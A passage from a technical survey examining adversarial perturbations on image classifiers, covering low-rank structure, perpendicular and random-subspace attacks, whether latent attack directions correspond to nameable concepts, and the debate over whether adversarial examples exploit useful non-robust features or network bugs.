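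The argument often places no limit on the gradients in a hidden layer. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the gradients with respect to the activations can span up to 999 dimensions, but the layer that Mikriukov and colleagues studied in ResNet18 has only 512 channels. The argument does limit the gradients in ResNet50, where the scores are linear in the 2,048 averaged features, so the gradients for all images lie within the same 999 dimensions. But this bound applies only to the gradient in feature space, and a latent perturbation can also extend into dimensions that don't affect the scores.

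### Low rank inside a single picture

Liu and colleagues support their theory with the singular values of perturbations within single images, described earlier, and with a reconstruction test on 1,000 images. When they kept only the top 20% of the singular values of each Carlini–Wagner perturbation, the median L2 length rose from 2.27 to 2.44.

The median length rose from 2.27 to 2.44 even though discarding singular values always shortens a perturbation, so the researchers presumably lengthened the truncated perturbations until they fooled the network again. If so, and if the scores change linearly, a perturbation that keeps a share s of its squared length after truncation must end up 1/√s times as long as the original. The observed increase then corresponds to s ≈ 0.87. The perturbations clearly have more structure than noise, because in a square matrix of pure noise the top 20% of singular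 values hold only about 54% of the squared length, which would have raised the median to about 3.1.

But this is structure in the arrangement of pixels. A perturbation made of broad vertical stripes has low rank in this sense even if the stripes are in different places in every image and no two perturbations point in the same direction. Research on adversarial perturbations uses "low rank" in at least four ways:

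| What the matrix contains | Example | What a low rank means |
|---|---|---|
| The pixels of one perturbation | Reconstruction test by Liu and colleagues | The pattern is simple |
| The gradients of all class scores at one image | Proof by Liu and colleagues | Few directions matter near that image |
| One boundary normal or gradient per image | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, Dohmatob and colleagues | Images share directions in pixel space |
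| One or more latent perturbations per image | PCA by Mikriukov and colleagues | Images share directions in feature space |

Only the last row is about a global linear decomposition. The third row is the most closely related to it, because shared pixel directions would produce shared latent directions if the Jacobian were similar at every image.

### Counting perpendicular attacks

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) asked how many perpendicular perturbations can fool a network on the same image. Let g be the gradient of the loss, ε the maximum L2 length of a perturbation, and γ the increase in loss that causes a misclassification. If the loss is approximately linear, we need perpendicular vectors r₁, …, r_k of length ε with r_i · g ≥ γ for each i.

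Each r_i must therefore have a cosine of at least α = γ/(ε‖g‖) with the gradient. The squared cosines of one vector with several perpendicular ones can't add up to more than 1, so kα² ≤ 1 and

k ≤ 1/α² = (ε‖g‖/γ)².

The limit is achievable, up to rounding and the number of pixels. Picture a k-dimensional cube whose diagonal points along the gradient. Its k edges are perpendicular to each other, and each has a cosine of 1/√k with the diagonal. (Tramèr and colleagues print the formula for α upside down, but their own conditions require this version.)

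The ratio γ/‖g‖ is the distance D to the boundary in the linear approximation, so k is about (ε/D)². When ε = D, only the gradient direction works. Increasing ε to 2D allows four perpendicular attacks, and increasing it to 10D allows a hundred.

Tramèr and colleagues used the method to search for such directions on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with a budget of 5. The table shows the average number found per image and how many of them also fooled a second network.

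| Networks | Directions that fool the first network | Directions that fool both |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 |

For the most vulnerable images, they found more than 200 directions in the fully connected network. In a related network, the boundary was 1.64 away from an image on average, and at that distance the formula predicts only about nine directions. Averages can mislead because the number of directions, k, depends on the square of 1/D, where D is the distance to the boundary, so a few images close to the boundary contribute very large counts.

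Random perturbations from the space these directions span also fooled the first fully connected network in 99% of cases and the second in 89%. Near a flat boundary, a vector and its opposite can't both fool the network, so the perturbations were probably mixtures of the directions with mostly positive weights, although Tramèr and colleagues don't describe how they drew them. In that case, the successful perturbations would fill a cone around the gradient.

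The number of directions found also depends on the search method. A method that searches only the region where the network is exactly linear found an average of 2.58 directions in the same fully connected network.

### Attacks in random subspaces

Randomly chosen directions can also fool a network. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, let PGD change each image only within its own random subspace V. In most experiments, V was a random selection of pixel values. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a ResNet50 for ImageNet.

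For a given network, the success rate was almost entirely a function of one number,

ε·(dim V/dim X)^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

where X is the whole input space and p is the type of size limit (2 for L2, ∞ for L∞). Doubling the budget therefore has the same effect as a certain increase in the number of dimensions.

A linear classifier with weight vector w explains the formula. Within V, the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary has size |f(x)|/‖w_V‖_q, where w_V is the part of w in V. If V consists of a random 1% of the pixel values, w_V has on average 1% of the sum Σ|w_i|^q, so its q-norm is about 0.01^(1/q) times that of w. The attacker needs to increase the budget by the inverse of this factor:

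| Share of dimensions available | Budget under an L2 limit | Budget under an L∞ limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 32 times | 1,000 times |

Under L∞, the perturbation size in the last row is usually impossible, because a pixel value can't change by more than its full range. Under an L1 limit, which caps the sum of all pixel changes, q is infinite and the formula predicts no increase in the required perturbation size, but the measurements deviated from the formula.

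Godfrey and colleagues see the close fit as evidence that adversarial examples result from locally linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces. They also stress that specially chosen subspaces probably do better than random ones. We estimate that an L2 attack within a random subspace with 100 of ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions needs about 39 times the unrestricted budget, because the subspace contains so little of the gradient. If a network's 100 leading directions contained half of each gradient's squared length, an attack within them would need only 1.4 times the unrestricted budget. An attacker who has to search by trial and error would therefore gain a lot from knowing the leading directions.

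### What works when the best direction is off limits?

Many perpendicular attacks can succeed, and so can attacks within random subspaces, even if only one direction matters. The formulas for both come from a linear classifier with two classes, whose score changes only along w. A hundred mutually perpendicular attacks can fool this classifier because each has a cosine of at least 0.1 with w, and a random subspace works because w has a small component in it. To test whether only one direction matters, we would have to forbid any movement along the best direction and attack again, in which case no attack of any length would fool the linear classifier.

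Tramèr and colleagues approximated the loss of a smooth MNIST network to second order, found the best perturbation, and then looked for the best one perpendicular to the gradient. The second perturbation did not fool the network, so this method found only one direction per image. But a second-order approximation is accurate only near the original image, and an attack that allows larger perturbations can reach points where the gradient has a different direction.

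For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, Paiton and colleagues looked for the shortest perturbation that changes the network's classification, then repeatedly for the shortest one perpendicular to all those already found, up to 50. The distance to the decision boundary grew fastest over the first few directions. In the ordinarily trained network, people could hardly notice even the 50th perturbation. In a network trained on adversarial examples, the perturbations became noticeable at around the 20th. They stopped at 50 because of computing time, so there may be many more such directions.

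A linear classifier would have allowed at most nine of these perturbations. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so an image of a dog has nine boundaries with other classes, and their normals span at most nine dimensions. Each of the shortest perturbations lies within this span, so after at most nine of them, nothing perpendicular to them all can change the class. Finding 50 requires a boundary that bends, or gradients that change along the way. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence than the earlier counts against the idea that only a few directions fool a network.

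The evidence is less complete for mixtures of the 50 directions. Paiton and colleagues tested 100 random mixtures for each image and found that the boundary usually remained close. But they could include only mixtures that reached the boundary within the valid range of pixel values, and for the ordinary network this was sometimes as few as 40% of them. The boundary may be much further away for the rest.

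An image can also be pushed into many different wrong classes, which suggests that many different perturbations can fool the network. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of pixels increases. It also reports that pushing an image into a chosen class takes only a slightly larger perturbation than pushing it into any wrong class, and that this gap narrows as images get larger.

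In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) give the best evidence for a small set of indispensable directions. For each MNIST image, they used the network's weights and activations to calculate a subspace with at most one dimension per hidden layer. Removing this subspace from small adversarial perturbations cut their success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%. Removing a random subspace of the same size cut it only to 25.42%, which suggests that most of the successful attacks depended on the few directions in the calculated subspace.

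But Johnson and Rim edited finished perturbations and didn't let the attacker search again in the remaining dimensions. A new search with the same budget would succeed at least 9.20% of the time, and perhaps much more often. They also calculated a new subspace for each image, so their low-rank result applies only near a single image. Paiton and colleagues also didn't compare directions between images, so we don't know whether the 50 directions for one dog resemble the 50 for another.

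Both findings can be true, because attackers who minimise the size of a perturbation use the directions in which the smallest change fools the network. The principal components of their attacks therefore show which directions they used, but reveal little about which others would have worked. The same caution applies in feature space. Mikriukov and colleagues allowed any latent perturbation in their attacks, and those in the taxi map appeared to converge on two recurring components.

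ResNet50's last layer requires movement along w_t − w_s but no second shared direction. To test whether attacks need one anyway, we could remove the part of each recurring component that lies along w_t − w_s, add a penalty for moving along what remains, and run the attacks again. If they reached "taxi" with almost the same pixel budget, the remainder would be convenient for attacks but not necessary. If they needed a budget several times larger, the network would have few other directions that attacks could use with small pixel changes.

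## Do the directions stand for concepts a person could name?

Nobody has described what the two recurring components in attacks on "taxi" look like. They could correspond to yellow paint and a roof sign, or to mixtures of channels that have no name. Mikriukov and colleagues would call them "concepts" either way, because they don't require a concept to be interpretable. Their phrase "few meaningful directions" summarises the PCA counts, which measure variance and don't show whether the directions are meaningful. They switch to NMF because earlier research found that it produces more meaningful directions than other methods, but they don't test this on perturbations.

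### Fire trucks attacked towards "taxi"

Mikriukov and colleagues named some components in a different experiment, which decomposed the activations instead of the perturbations. They decomposed activations from a late layer of ResNet18 for clean images of fire trucks, images attacked with the basic iterative method, and images attacked with Carlini–Wagner. For each component, they looked at the two most relevant images and the regions where the component was strongest.

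A "windshield" component appeared in all three sets, but after the attacks it highlighted different regions, and one of its two example images changed. A "cabin bottom" component fell from first to third place in importance under both attacks. The basic iterative method also produced a new component that the researchers could not interpret. So the named components were already present in the clean images, and the one that the attack clearly added has no name. (They left out the patch results, where the decomposition predictably found the banana patch itself.)

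It is hard to tell how much of this change the attack caused. NMF can return different components when it starts from different random values, and any large disturbance of the activations might reorder them. The experiment didn't repeat the decomposition on the clean images or compare the attack with random noise. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the rank correlation between the components' importance before and after was 0.6. If there were five components, as their numbering suggests, about one random ordering in six would give a correlation at least that high, so this result can't show whether the order changed slightly or was thoroughly shuffled.

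### Names chosen before the attack

It's easy to find a name after looking at a few striking images. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem with network dissection, which uses images in which people have outlined colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each channel, the method marks the regions where the channel's activation is in its top 5% and compares them with the outlined regions. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. A channel counts as a detector for its best-matching property if the score exceeds 0.04. This is a low threshold, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area.

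Xu and colleagues applied these names to attacks on ResNet-152. When an attack changed "table lamp" to "studio couch", lamp detectors in the last block responded less and sofa detectors responded more. When another attack changed "airliner" to "seashore", airplane detectors responded less and beach detectors responded more. A detector for blue in an early layer responded to both the clean and the attacked airliner, which makes sense because sky and sea are both blue.

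They also found that the channels that untargeted attacks changed most had higher naming scores than the same number of randomly chosen channels, with p below 0.05 in most comparisons. The link was stronger in deep layers. This is good evidence that attacks also affect channels with a recognisable meaning, but it doesn't show that those channels cause the misclassification.

The sofa and beach detectors are less informative than they look. As in ResNet50, only average pooling and a linear layer follow the last block. A channel that responds to sofas probably has a positive weight for "studio couch", so an attack that raises that class's score will usually raise the channel's activation too. "Sofa" is then almost another name for the target class. "Blue" is more informative because many classes share that property.

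Features of the original class can also survive an attack. *HINT* (2022) describes PGD attacks meant to make a network classify images of various classes as "bird". In an image of a coffee mug, where most shapes are round, the region responsible for "bird" was the only pointed shape. In an attacked image of a lion, a classifier for "mammal" still highlighted most of the face, much as it did in the clean image.

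### Ovals, spheres and yellow

Researchers can also look for a property in a combination of channels by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from a layer's activations. In an exploratory experiment, two people labelled pictures of 36 kinds of fruit and vegetables for colour, shape and background. The researchers then trained one probe for each property and layer, using activations from CLIP's image encoder.

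They then attacked a picture of a lemon until the classifier labeled it a tomato. In the last layer, the output of the "ovaloid" probe fell and that of the "sphere" probe rose. In the first and middle layers they examined, the "sphere" output did not change. When they attacked a lemon towards "banana", the output of the "yellow" probe did not change in any of the three layers.

The attack seems to swap one shape for another while leaving a shared colour unchanged. But the researchers weren't confident that their probes measured the intended properties. They suspected that "sphere" might appear in late layers because of how they had labelled the data, and probes designed to be more robust did not improve their checks. Some labels were also nearly equivalent to a group of classes. For example, "pulp" meant little more than "orange or lemon".

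That last problem could explain the whole pattern. Let μ₁, …, μ₃₆ be the average activations of the 36 classes in a late layer. If these vectors are linearly independent, then for any choice of yes or no for each class, there is a vector p with

p · μ_k = 1 for every "yes" class and p · μ_k = 0 for every "no" class.

A linear probe can therefore learn any grouping of the classes, including a meaningless one, such as whether a class's name has an even number of letters. "Lemon" has five letters and "tomato" has six, so this probe's output would rise as an attack made the network classify a lemon as a tomato. It would rise only in late layers, because the classes are not yet well separated in early ones. The rise would not show that the attack had added a feature representing even-length names.

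Probes for such arbitrary groupings would be a good control. Tracking "yellow" during the attack towards "tomato" would also help. It should fall, and if it didn't, its stability in the banana attack would mean little.

### Separating a property from its class

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that if the labels for a property are correlated with other properties, the resulting vector points to a mixture of them. The usual remedy is to take all the training examples from one class. For "sphere", this would mean comparing round tomatoes with elongated ones. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept activation vectors* that the vector can also depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of examples without the property.

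Another remedy is to make artificial images in which the properties vary independently. In real photographs, only stop signs are octagonal and only stop signs carry the word "STOP", so a probe can't learn the two properties separately. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, generated 7,227 traffic signs with randomly combined shapes, colours and symbols, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign.

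The table shows how well probes detect each kind of property in five networks trained on real traffic signs. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of actual cases that are detected, and a perfect score is 1.

| Network | Colour | Shape | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.456 |
| M3 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.530 |
| ResNet-8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.448 |
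| VGG-16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.653 |
| Vision transformer | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.223 |

Colour and shape therefore have their own directions in these networks, independent of the class. The low scores for symbols are harder to interpret because some symbols appeared in as few as 15 pictures, which may have been too few for the probes to learn from. Dankworth and colleagues also mixed some real traffic signs into the probes' training data, which may have brought back part of the correlation.

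They then attacked rules that connect properties to classes, such as "a sign is a stop sign exactly when it is red, octagonal and shows the stop symbol". An attack can break this rule without changing the class, for example if the network still classifies the image as a stop sign but the probe no longer detects an octagon. In LeNet-5, these attacks changed the class of 69% of traffic signs, compared with 94% for ordinary PGD. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) describes an attack that changes the predicted class without changing any of the predicted properties. It runs PGD but cancels or reverses pixel changes that are about to alter a property prediction. A change in a named property is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a change of class, at least in these models.

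Interpretations of these directions can be wrong. *GCAV* (2025) reports that an attack on the example images used to define "dotted" raised the measured importance of dots for the class "zebra" from 0.52 to 0.96, without any change to the network. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) also shows that subtle changes to the examples can change the interpretation.

We call a direction "sphere" because activations move along it when a picture contains a sphere. When a picture of a lemon is attacked, its activations move along the same direction even though it contains no sphere. The name then no longer describes the picture, and it's justified only if later layers treat the shift as they would treat a real sphere. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) contains a small test of this kind. One attack made a network classify an essentially random noise image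 as a zebra with 100% confidence, and another made it classify an ordinary non-zebra picture as a zebra with 99% confidence. The scores for the concept "striped" were distributed differently for these images than for real zebras, so the network didn't use stripes in quite the same way to reach the same answer.

### Attacks made inside an image generator

The directions are easiest to name when the attack can't set pixels freely. The face attack BoundStyle uses StyleGAN3, a network that generates an image from a list of numbers called a latent code. BoundStyle changes this code until a face-recognition network no longer matches two photographs of the same person. A PCA of these changes in *StyleAT* has components that include ageing and head pose. These components are directions in the generator's latent space, not in the feature space of the network under attack.

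The researchers named each component after looking at the five faces that scored highest on it. The first made people look older, with thinner hair and more beard, and the third made them look younger, with smoother skin. Principal components are perpendicular, so the third can't be the first in reverse. If the first were a pure age direction, younger faces should score lowest on it, but the researchers looked only at the highest-scoring faces. Both components probably mix age with something else.

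These edits are also clearly perceptible. In one study, 181 participants judged about 85% of unaltered pairs correctly. They judged only 33.2% correctly when BoundStyle had altered one of two photographs of the same person at the strength used for the PCA.

StyleGAN3 produces faces, so a random change to its latent code would probably also alter age, lighting or pose. A PCA of random changes of the same length would show whether the attack's components are any easier to name than components of random changes. Without that comparison, the names describe changes the generator can make and are only indirect evidence of what the face-recognition network is sensitive to.

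However, editing a latent code doesn't guarantee meaningful changes. DiffPrivate, an attack that edits the latent code of a different kind of generator, appears to hide pixel noise in its pictures. Defences that remove noise raised recognition accuracy by up to 36.6 percentage points under DiffPrivate, but by at most 6 points under BoundStyle. This supports the claim that BoundStyle succeeds through visible edits, even if its components are named imprecisely.

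In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2022), Casper, Nadeau and colleagues altered the internal activations of the generator BigGAN to produce patches that make ResNet50 choose a target class. The optimisation penalised fine-grained patterns, and some versions also rewarded realism and resemblance to a specific class other than the target. These choices partly explain why the patches are easy to describe.

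But an accurate description of a patch may not explain why the patch works. Casper and colleagues asked whether their patches fool the network through their interpretable qualities or through "hidden motifs". The patches that made the network mistake bees for flies contained colourful circles, so they predicted that a traffic light would have the same effect and pasted a photograph of one into a picture of a bee. The network's answer changed from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence. Nobody had optimised the pixels of the traffic light, so a hidden adversarial pattern is an unlikely explanation.

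This is stronger evidence than a plausible name, but it doesn't establish how often such predictions succeed. Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural images for most combinations of classes, and they show the six pictures out of 50 in which confidence in the target rose most. They call the evaluation a proof of concept. It also concerns visible patches. The same test is difficult for perturbations that look like noise, because they contain no visible object to paste.

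### From a concept to an attack

We can also start with a named direction and try to build an attack from it. *Concept Boundary Vectors* does this with a small network for handwritten digits, treating each digit as a concept. To get from "0" to "2", the method finds pairs of activations, one from each digit, that lie close together across the boundary. It scales the difference within each pair to length 1 and looks for the vector that is most similar to these differences on average. It then adds this vector to the activations of a 0 until the network classifies them as a 2. Finally, an optimiser looks for pixel noise that causes the same shift in activations.

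The resulting images still looked mostly like zeros, but the network classified them as twos. They were closer to the originals than images made with a vector from a linear probe. A direction calculated only from clean images can therefore guide an attack.

However, the "concepts" here are the classes themselves. Only a simple non-linear function and one linear layer come after the activations, so a vector from "0" to "2" may represent little more than a push towards the answer "2". The vectors also tend to add up: the one from 1 to 2 plus the one from 2 to 3 usually resembles the one from 1 to 3 more than it resembles other vectors starting at 1. But differences between class averages do this automatically, since

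(μ₂ − μ₁) + (μ₃ − μ₂) = μ₃ − μ₁.

A property that isn't a class, such as "striped", would be a better starting point. We could learn a direction for it from images of fabrics and wallpaper, then search for a small pixel change that moves a horse image's features along that direction and as little as possible in others. If the network then classified the image as a zebra, stripes would help explain the error in a way that the class "2" does not.

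Such tests can use concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named properties and then use those to choose the class. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) reports that small pixel changes can cause a model of this kind, trained on birds, to misclassify images by manipulating the named properties. But the designers built those properties into the model, so the result doesn't tell us whether attacks on ordinary networks use nameable directions.

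### What would count as evidence

Suppose someone suggests that one of the two recurring "taxi" components stands for yellow. Testing this requires fixing the name beforehand and using new images. A rater who doesn't know where the component came from could see two sets of images, one with high values along the component and one with average values, and choose which set fits "yellow" better. In 40 such choices, guessing gives 20 correct answers on average, and 27 or more only about 2% of the time.

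Even 35 correct answers would not be enough to show that the component stands for a concept people can name, because Szegedy and colleagues found that random directions can also pick out similar images. The same raters should therefore also judge random non-negative directions, made by shuffling the component's channels and named by other people in the same way.

The name should also predict what the direction does, including what it leaves alone. In ResNet50, this is easy to calculate. If u is the component's unit vector, moving every grid position one unit along u changes the score of class k by

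w_k · u,

whatever the image. We can compute this for all 1,000 classes without running a single picture. A direction for yellow should raise "lemon", "banana" and "school bus" as well as "taxi", and shouldn't raise "fire truck". If it raises "taxi" far more than any other class, "a push towards taxi" is a better description than "yellow".

If attacks work by adding parts a person could name, attacks whose target classes share a part should also share a component. An orange has no wheels, so turning it into a taxi and turning it into a fire truck should both involve a "wheel" component, while turning it into a zebra should not. Mikriukov and colleagues concluded that the components are specific to the target class, which fits a push towards one class better than it fits the addition of parts such as wheels or windshields. Their data already include attacks on oranges with all three targets,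 so they could compare the components directly.

A component can fail these tests without being arbitrary. It might respond to a pattern that predicts the class but that people can't see, or combine several features that each have a clear meaning.

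## Are the directions useful to the network but invisible to people?

A pattern can predict an image's class without meaning anything to a person. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that standard image datasets contain many such patterns, that classifiers learn them because they help, and that attacks work by changing them. If so, the recurring components in attacks on "taxi" could carry real information about taxis even if nobody can name them. The opposing view is that at least some attacks exploit bugs, meaning quirks of one trained network that are unrelated to how taxis look.

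### Good predictors that are easy to flip

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if its average agreement with the label,

ρ = E[y · f(x)],

is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image:

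E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the class on clean images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

For a linear feature, we can work out when this happens. Let f measure how far an image lies along a unit vector u in pixel space, in units of σ, the standard deviation of the images along u. An attacker with an L2 limit of ε can shift f by ε/σ, so the average agreement falls from ρ to ρ − ε/σ. Since ρ can't exceed 1, a direction with σ smaller than ε can't give a robust linear feature, however well it predicts the class.

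Take two made-up patterns with normally distributed noise:

| | Large pattern | Faint pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average value in the two classes | +1 and −1 | +0.1 and −0.1 |
| Standard deviation within a class | 1 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy when used alone | 84% | 98% |
| Accuracy after the worst change of 0.2 | 79% | 2% |

If the noise in the two patterns is independent, the most accurate classifier weights each pattern by its class average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. An image of class +1 then has an average score of 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. A change of 0.2 in the faint pattern lowers this score by 8, to −3, so the attack succeeds. The classifier relies on the faint pattern because it is the better predictor, not because training went wrong.

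### Learning from images that look mislabelled

To test whether perturbations contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong. For each image, they chose a target class, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier choose that class, and changed the label to match. A picture of a dog perturbed towards "frog" still looks like a dog, but its label is now "frog". They then trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on clean, correctly labelled ones.

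In one version, the target class was random. In the other, each class had a fixed target, so every dog was labeled "frog". A network that learned only the visible content in the second version would label clean dogs as frogs, and its accuracy on clean images would be close to zero.

| Training data | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
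| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gets 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the new networks had learned something about real frogs from images of other things. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations contain non-robust features of the target class, and that these features are enough to classify many clean images.

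Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured a flaw in the random version. If a visible feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and every attack shifts it by 0.1 towards the target, then with random targets the images labelled "cat" average 0.1 and those labelled "dog" average −0.1. A new network can learn this slight difference and then classify clean images by a feature that people can see. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten robust features alone, and it reached 23.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images. (Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that is Ilyas and colleagues' figure for Restricted ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%.) With fixed targets, the same classifier reached 6.81%, which is below chance, so the fixed-target result of 43.7% is more trustworthy.

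Non-robust features would also explain why an attack on one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-target images made by attacking a ResNet-50. The better an architecture did on clean images after this training, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 also fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture. Attacks on different images could share directions for a similar reason. If real taxis share faint patterns, any attack aimed at "taxi" can use them, whatever the original picture shows.

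### Attacks that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool a network without carrying any such information. The attack pushes one ResNet18 towards the target class while keeping ten other ResNet18s, trained from different random starting points, on the correct class. It minimises

(loss of the attacked network for the target class) + (average loss of the ten others for the true class).

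A pattern that really predicts the target class would tend to affect all eleven networks, so this attack avoids it. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10 with both kinds of perturbation. The new network was trained on images whose labels didn't match their visible content, such as dogs labeled "frog". The last column of the table gives the share of clean images that it classified according to those labels, such as clean dogs classified as "frog".

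| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools another network | New network: correct on clean images | New network: follows the visible content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ limit | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 limit | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack succeeds almost as often as PGD, but its perturbations hardly transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about the target class. Even ordinary PGD gives a mixed result under the L∞ limit, where the new network's predictions followed the visible content more often than the perturbation.

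Nakkiran also built a problem in which vulnerability comes only from overfitting. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of them have the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such images until it had memorised the wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to alter its answer on almost all test images. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

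The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also saw the failure to transfer as support for their account, because networks trained on the perturbations that didn't transfer also didn't learn useful features. The reply is fair, but it leaves a weaker claim than the original paper's title suggests. The remaining claim is that PGD perturbations contain useful features, although perturbations without them can fool a network just as reliably.

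Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a feature remains a weak point. Nakkiran calls it vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all natural images and differs only on inputs slightly away from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows non-robust features built from a robust feature and a useless one. They argue that their experiment rules these out as the explanation, since a network that learned them would not do well on clean images.

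Every successful attack on a ResNet18, as on a ResNet50, must move the final features some way along w_t − w_s. This includes both Nakkiran's attacks and PGD, but a new network learns about the target class only from the PGD perturbations. A direction shared by two attacks late in a network is therefore not evidence that the pixel patterns behind them contain information about the class.

We could test each of the two recurring "taxi" components by removing the part that lies along w_t − w_s and measuring how well the rest separates clean taxis from other clean vehicles, compared with a version of the component with shuffled channels. But ResNet50 learned its features to separate classes, so many directions in its last block might pass this test. A stricter test would change images of other classes so that their features move only along one component, label these images "taxi", and train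 a new network on them together with similarly relabelled images for other classes. If the new network recognised clean taxis, the component would correspond to something in the data; otherwise, it could still be a quirk of ResNet50.

### Useful for which kind of training?

Ilyas and colleagues tested usefulness only with supervised training, in which a network learns from class labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, extended the test to three methods that don't use labels:

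- contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same picture;
- masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden parts of a picture;
- diffusion models, which learn to remove noise.

They built a "non-robust" version of CIFAR-10 by slightly perturbing random pictures so that their features in an ordinary supervised network matched those of other pictures. They built a "robust" version in the same way, using a network trained to resist attacks. After training with each method, they fitted a linear classifier to the learned features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with the original images.

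For the worst of the four methods, this ratio was 0.791 with the robust images and 0.307 with the non-robust ones. Under supervised training, Ilyas and colleagues had found almost no difference between the robust images (0.854) and the non-robust ones (0.823). Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training and are not really useful.

The numbers are convincing, but the conclusion depends on how Li and colleagues define usefulness. They call a feature truly useful only if every method can learn good representations from it. A faint pattern can predict the class perfectly and still fail this test. Masked image modelling, for example, trains a network to reproduce pixel values accurately, and a pattern with very little variance hardly affects its score. Contrastive learning crops and recolours its pictures, which may destroy the pattern. The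 result therefore shows that other training methods make little use of these patterns, but the patterns may still be predictive.

Attacks show the same division. They transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-V3 that were all trained with labels, but poorly between two ResNet-50s when one was trained with labels and the other by contrastive learning. The division isn't absolute, though. Attacking the full contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simplified attack that just moved an image's features away from their clean values lowered it to 33.2%. Attacking the classification loss directly lowered it to 0.8%.

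All five networks in the 2024 study by Mikriukov and colleagues learned from ImageNet labels. If their latent directions reflect patterns that are useful to the network but invisible to people, a network of the same architecture trained by contrastive learning might show different directions.

Li and colleagues also weakened the evidence from training on robust images. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on these images produces a fairly robust network, which suggested that removing the invisible patterns removes most of the vulnerability. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks, the network classified 82% of clean images correctly but only 12% of attacked images under an L∞ limit of 4/255.

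### Why a perturbation can contain a class

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that the relabelling experiment should work in a simple case. They consider a network with one hidden layer, two classes, and training images x₁, …, x_N that are nearly perpendicular to each other. After long training, such a network has a linear decision boundary, given by the sign of

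f(z) = Σ_k λ_k y_k (x_k · z),

where the λ_k are positive weights. The best perturbation of length ε for any image is then

δ = ± ε v, with v = Σ_k λ_k y_k x_k / ‖Σ_k λ_k y_k x_k‖,

and the sign depends only on the target class. So v is a weighted sum of the training images of one class minus a weighted sum of those of the other. It contains information about both classes, although the sum of thousands of pictures needn't look like anything.

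A second network is then trained on the perturbed images with random target labels. Its boundary has two terms, one from the original pictures and one from the perturbations. Because the pictures' labels are now random, their contributions largely cancel. Each perturbation is +v or −v to match its label, so the perturbations' contributions add up, and their sum has the same sign as f(z). For a test image that slightly resembles all the training images, the second term grows faster than the first by a factor of about √N. With enough images, the second network therefore makes the same decisions as the first, except on test images that closely resemble a few training images.

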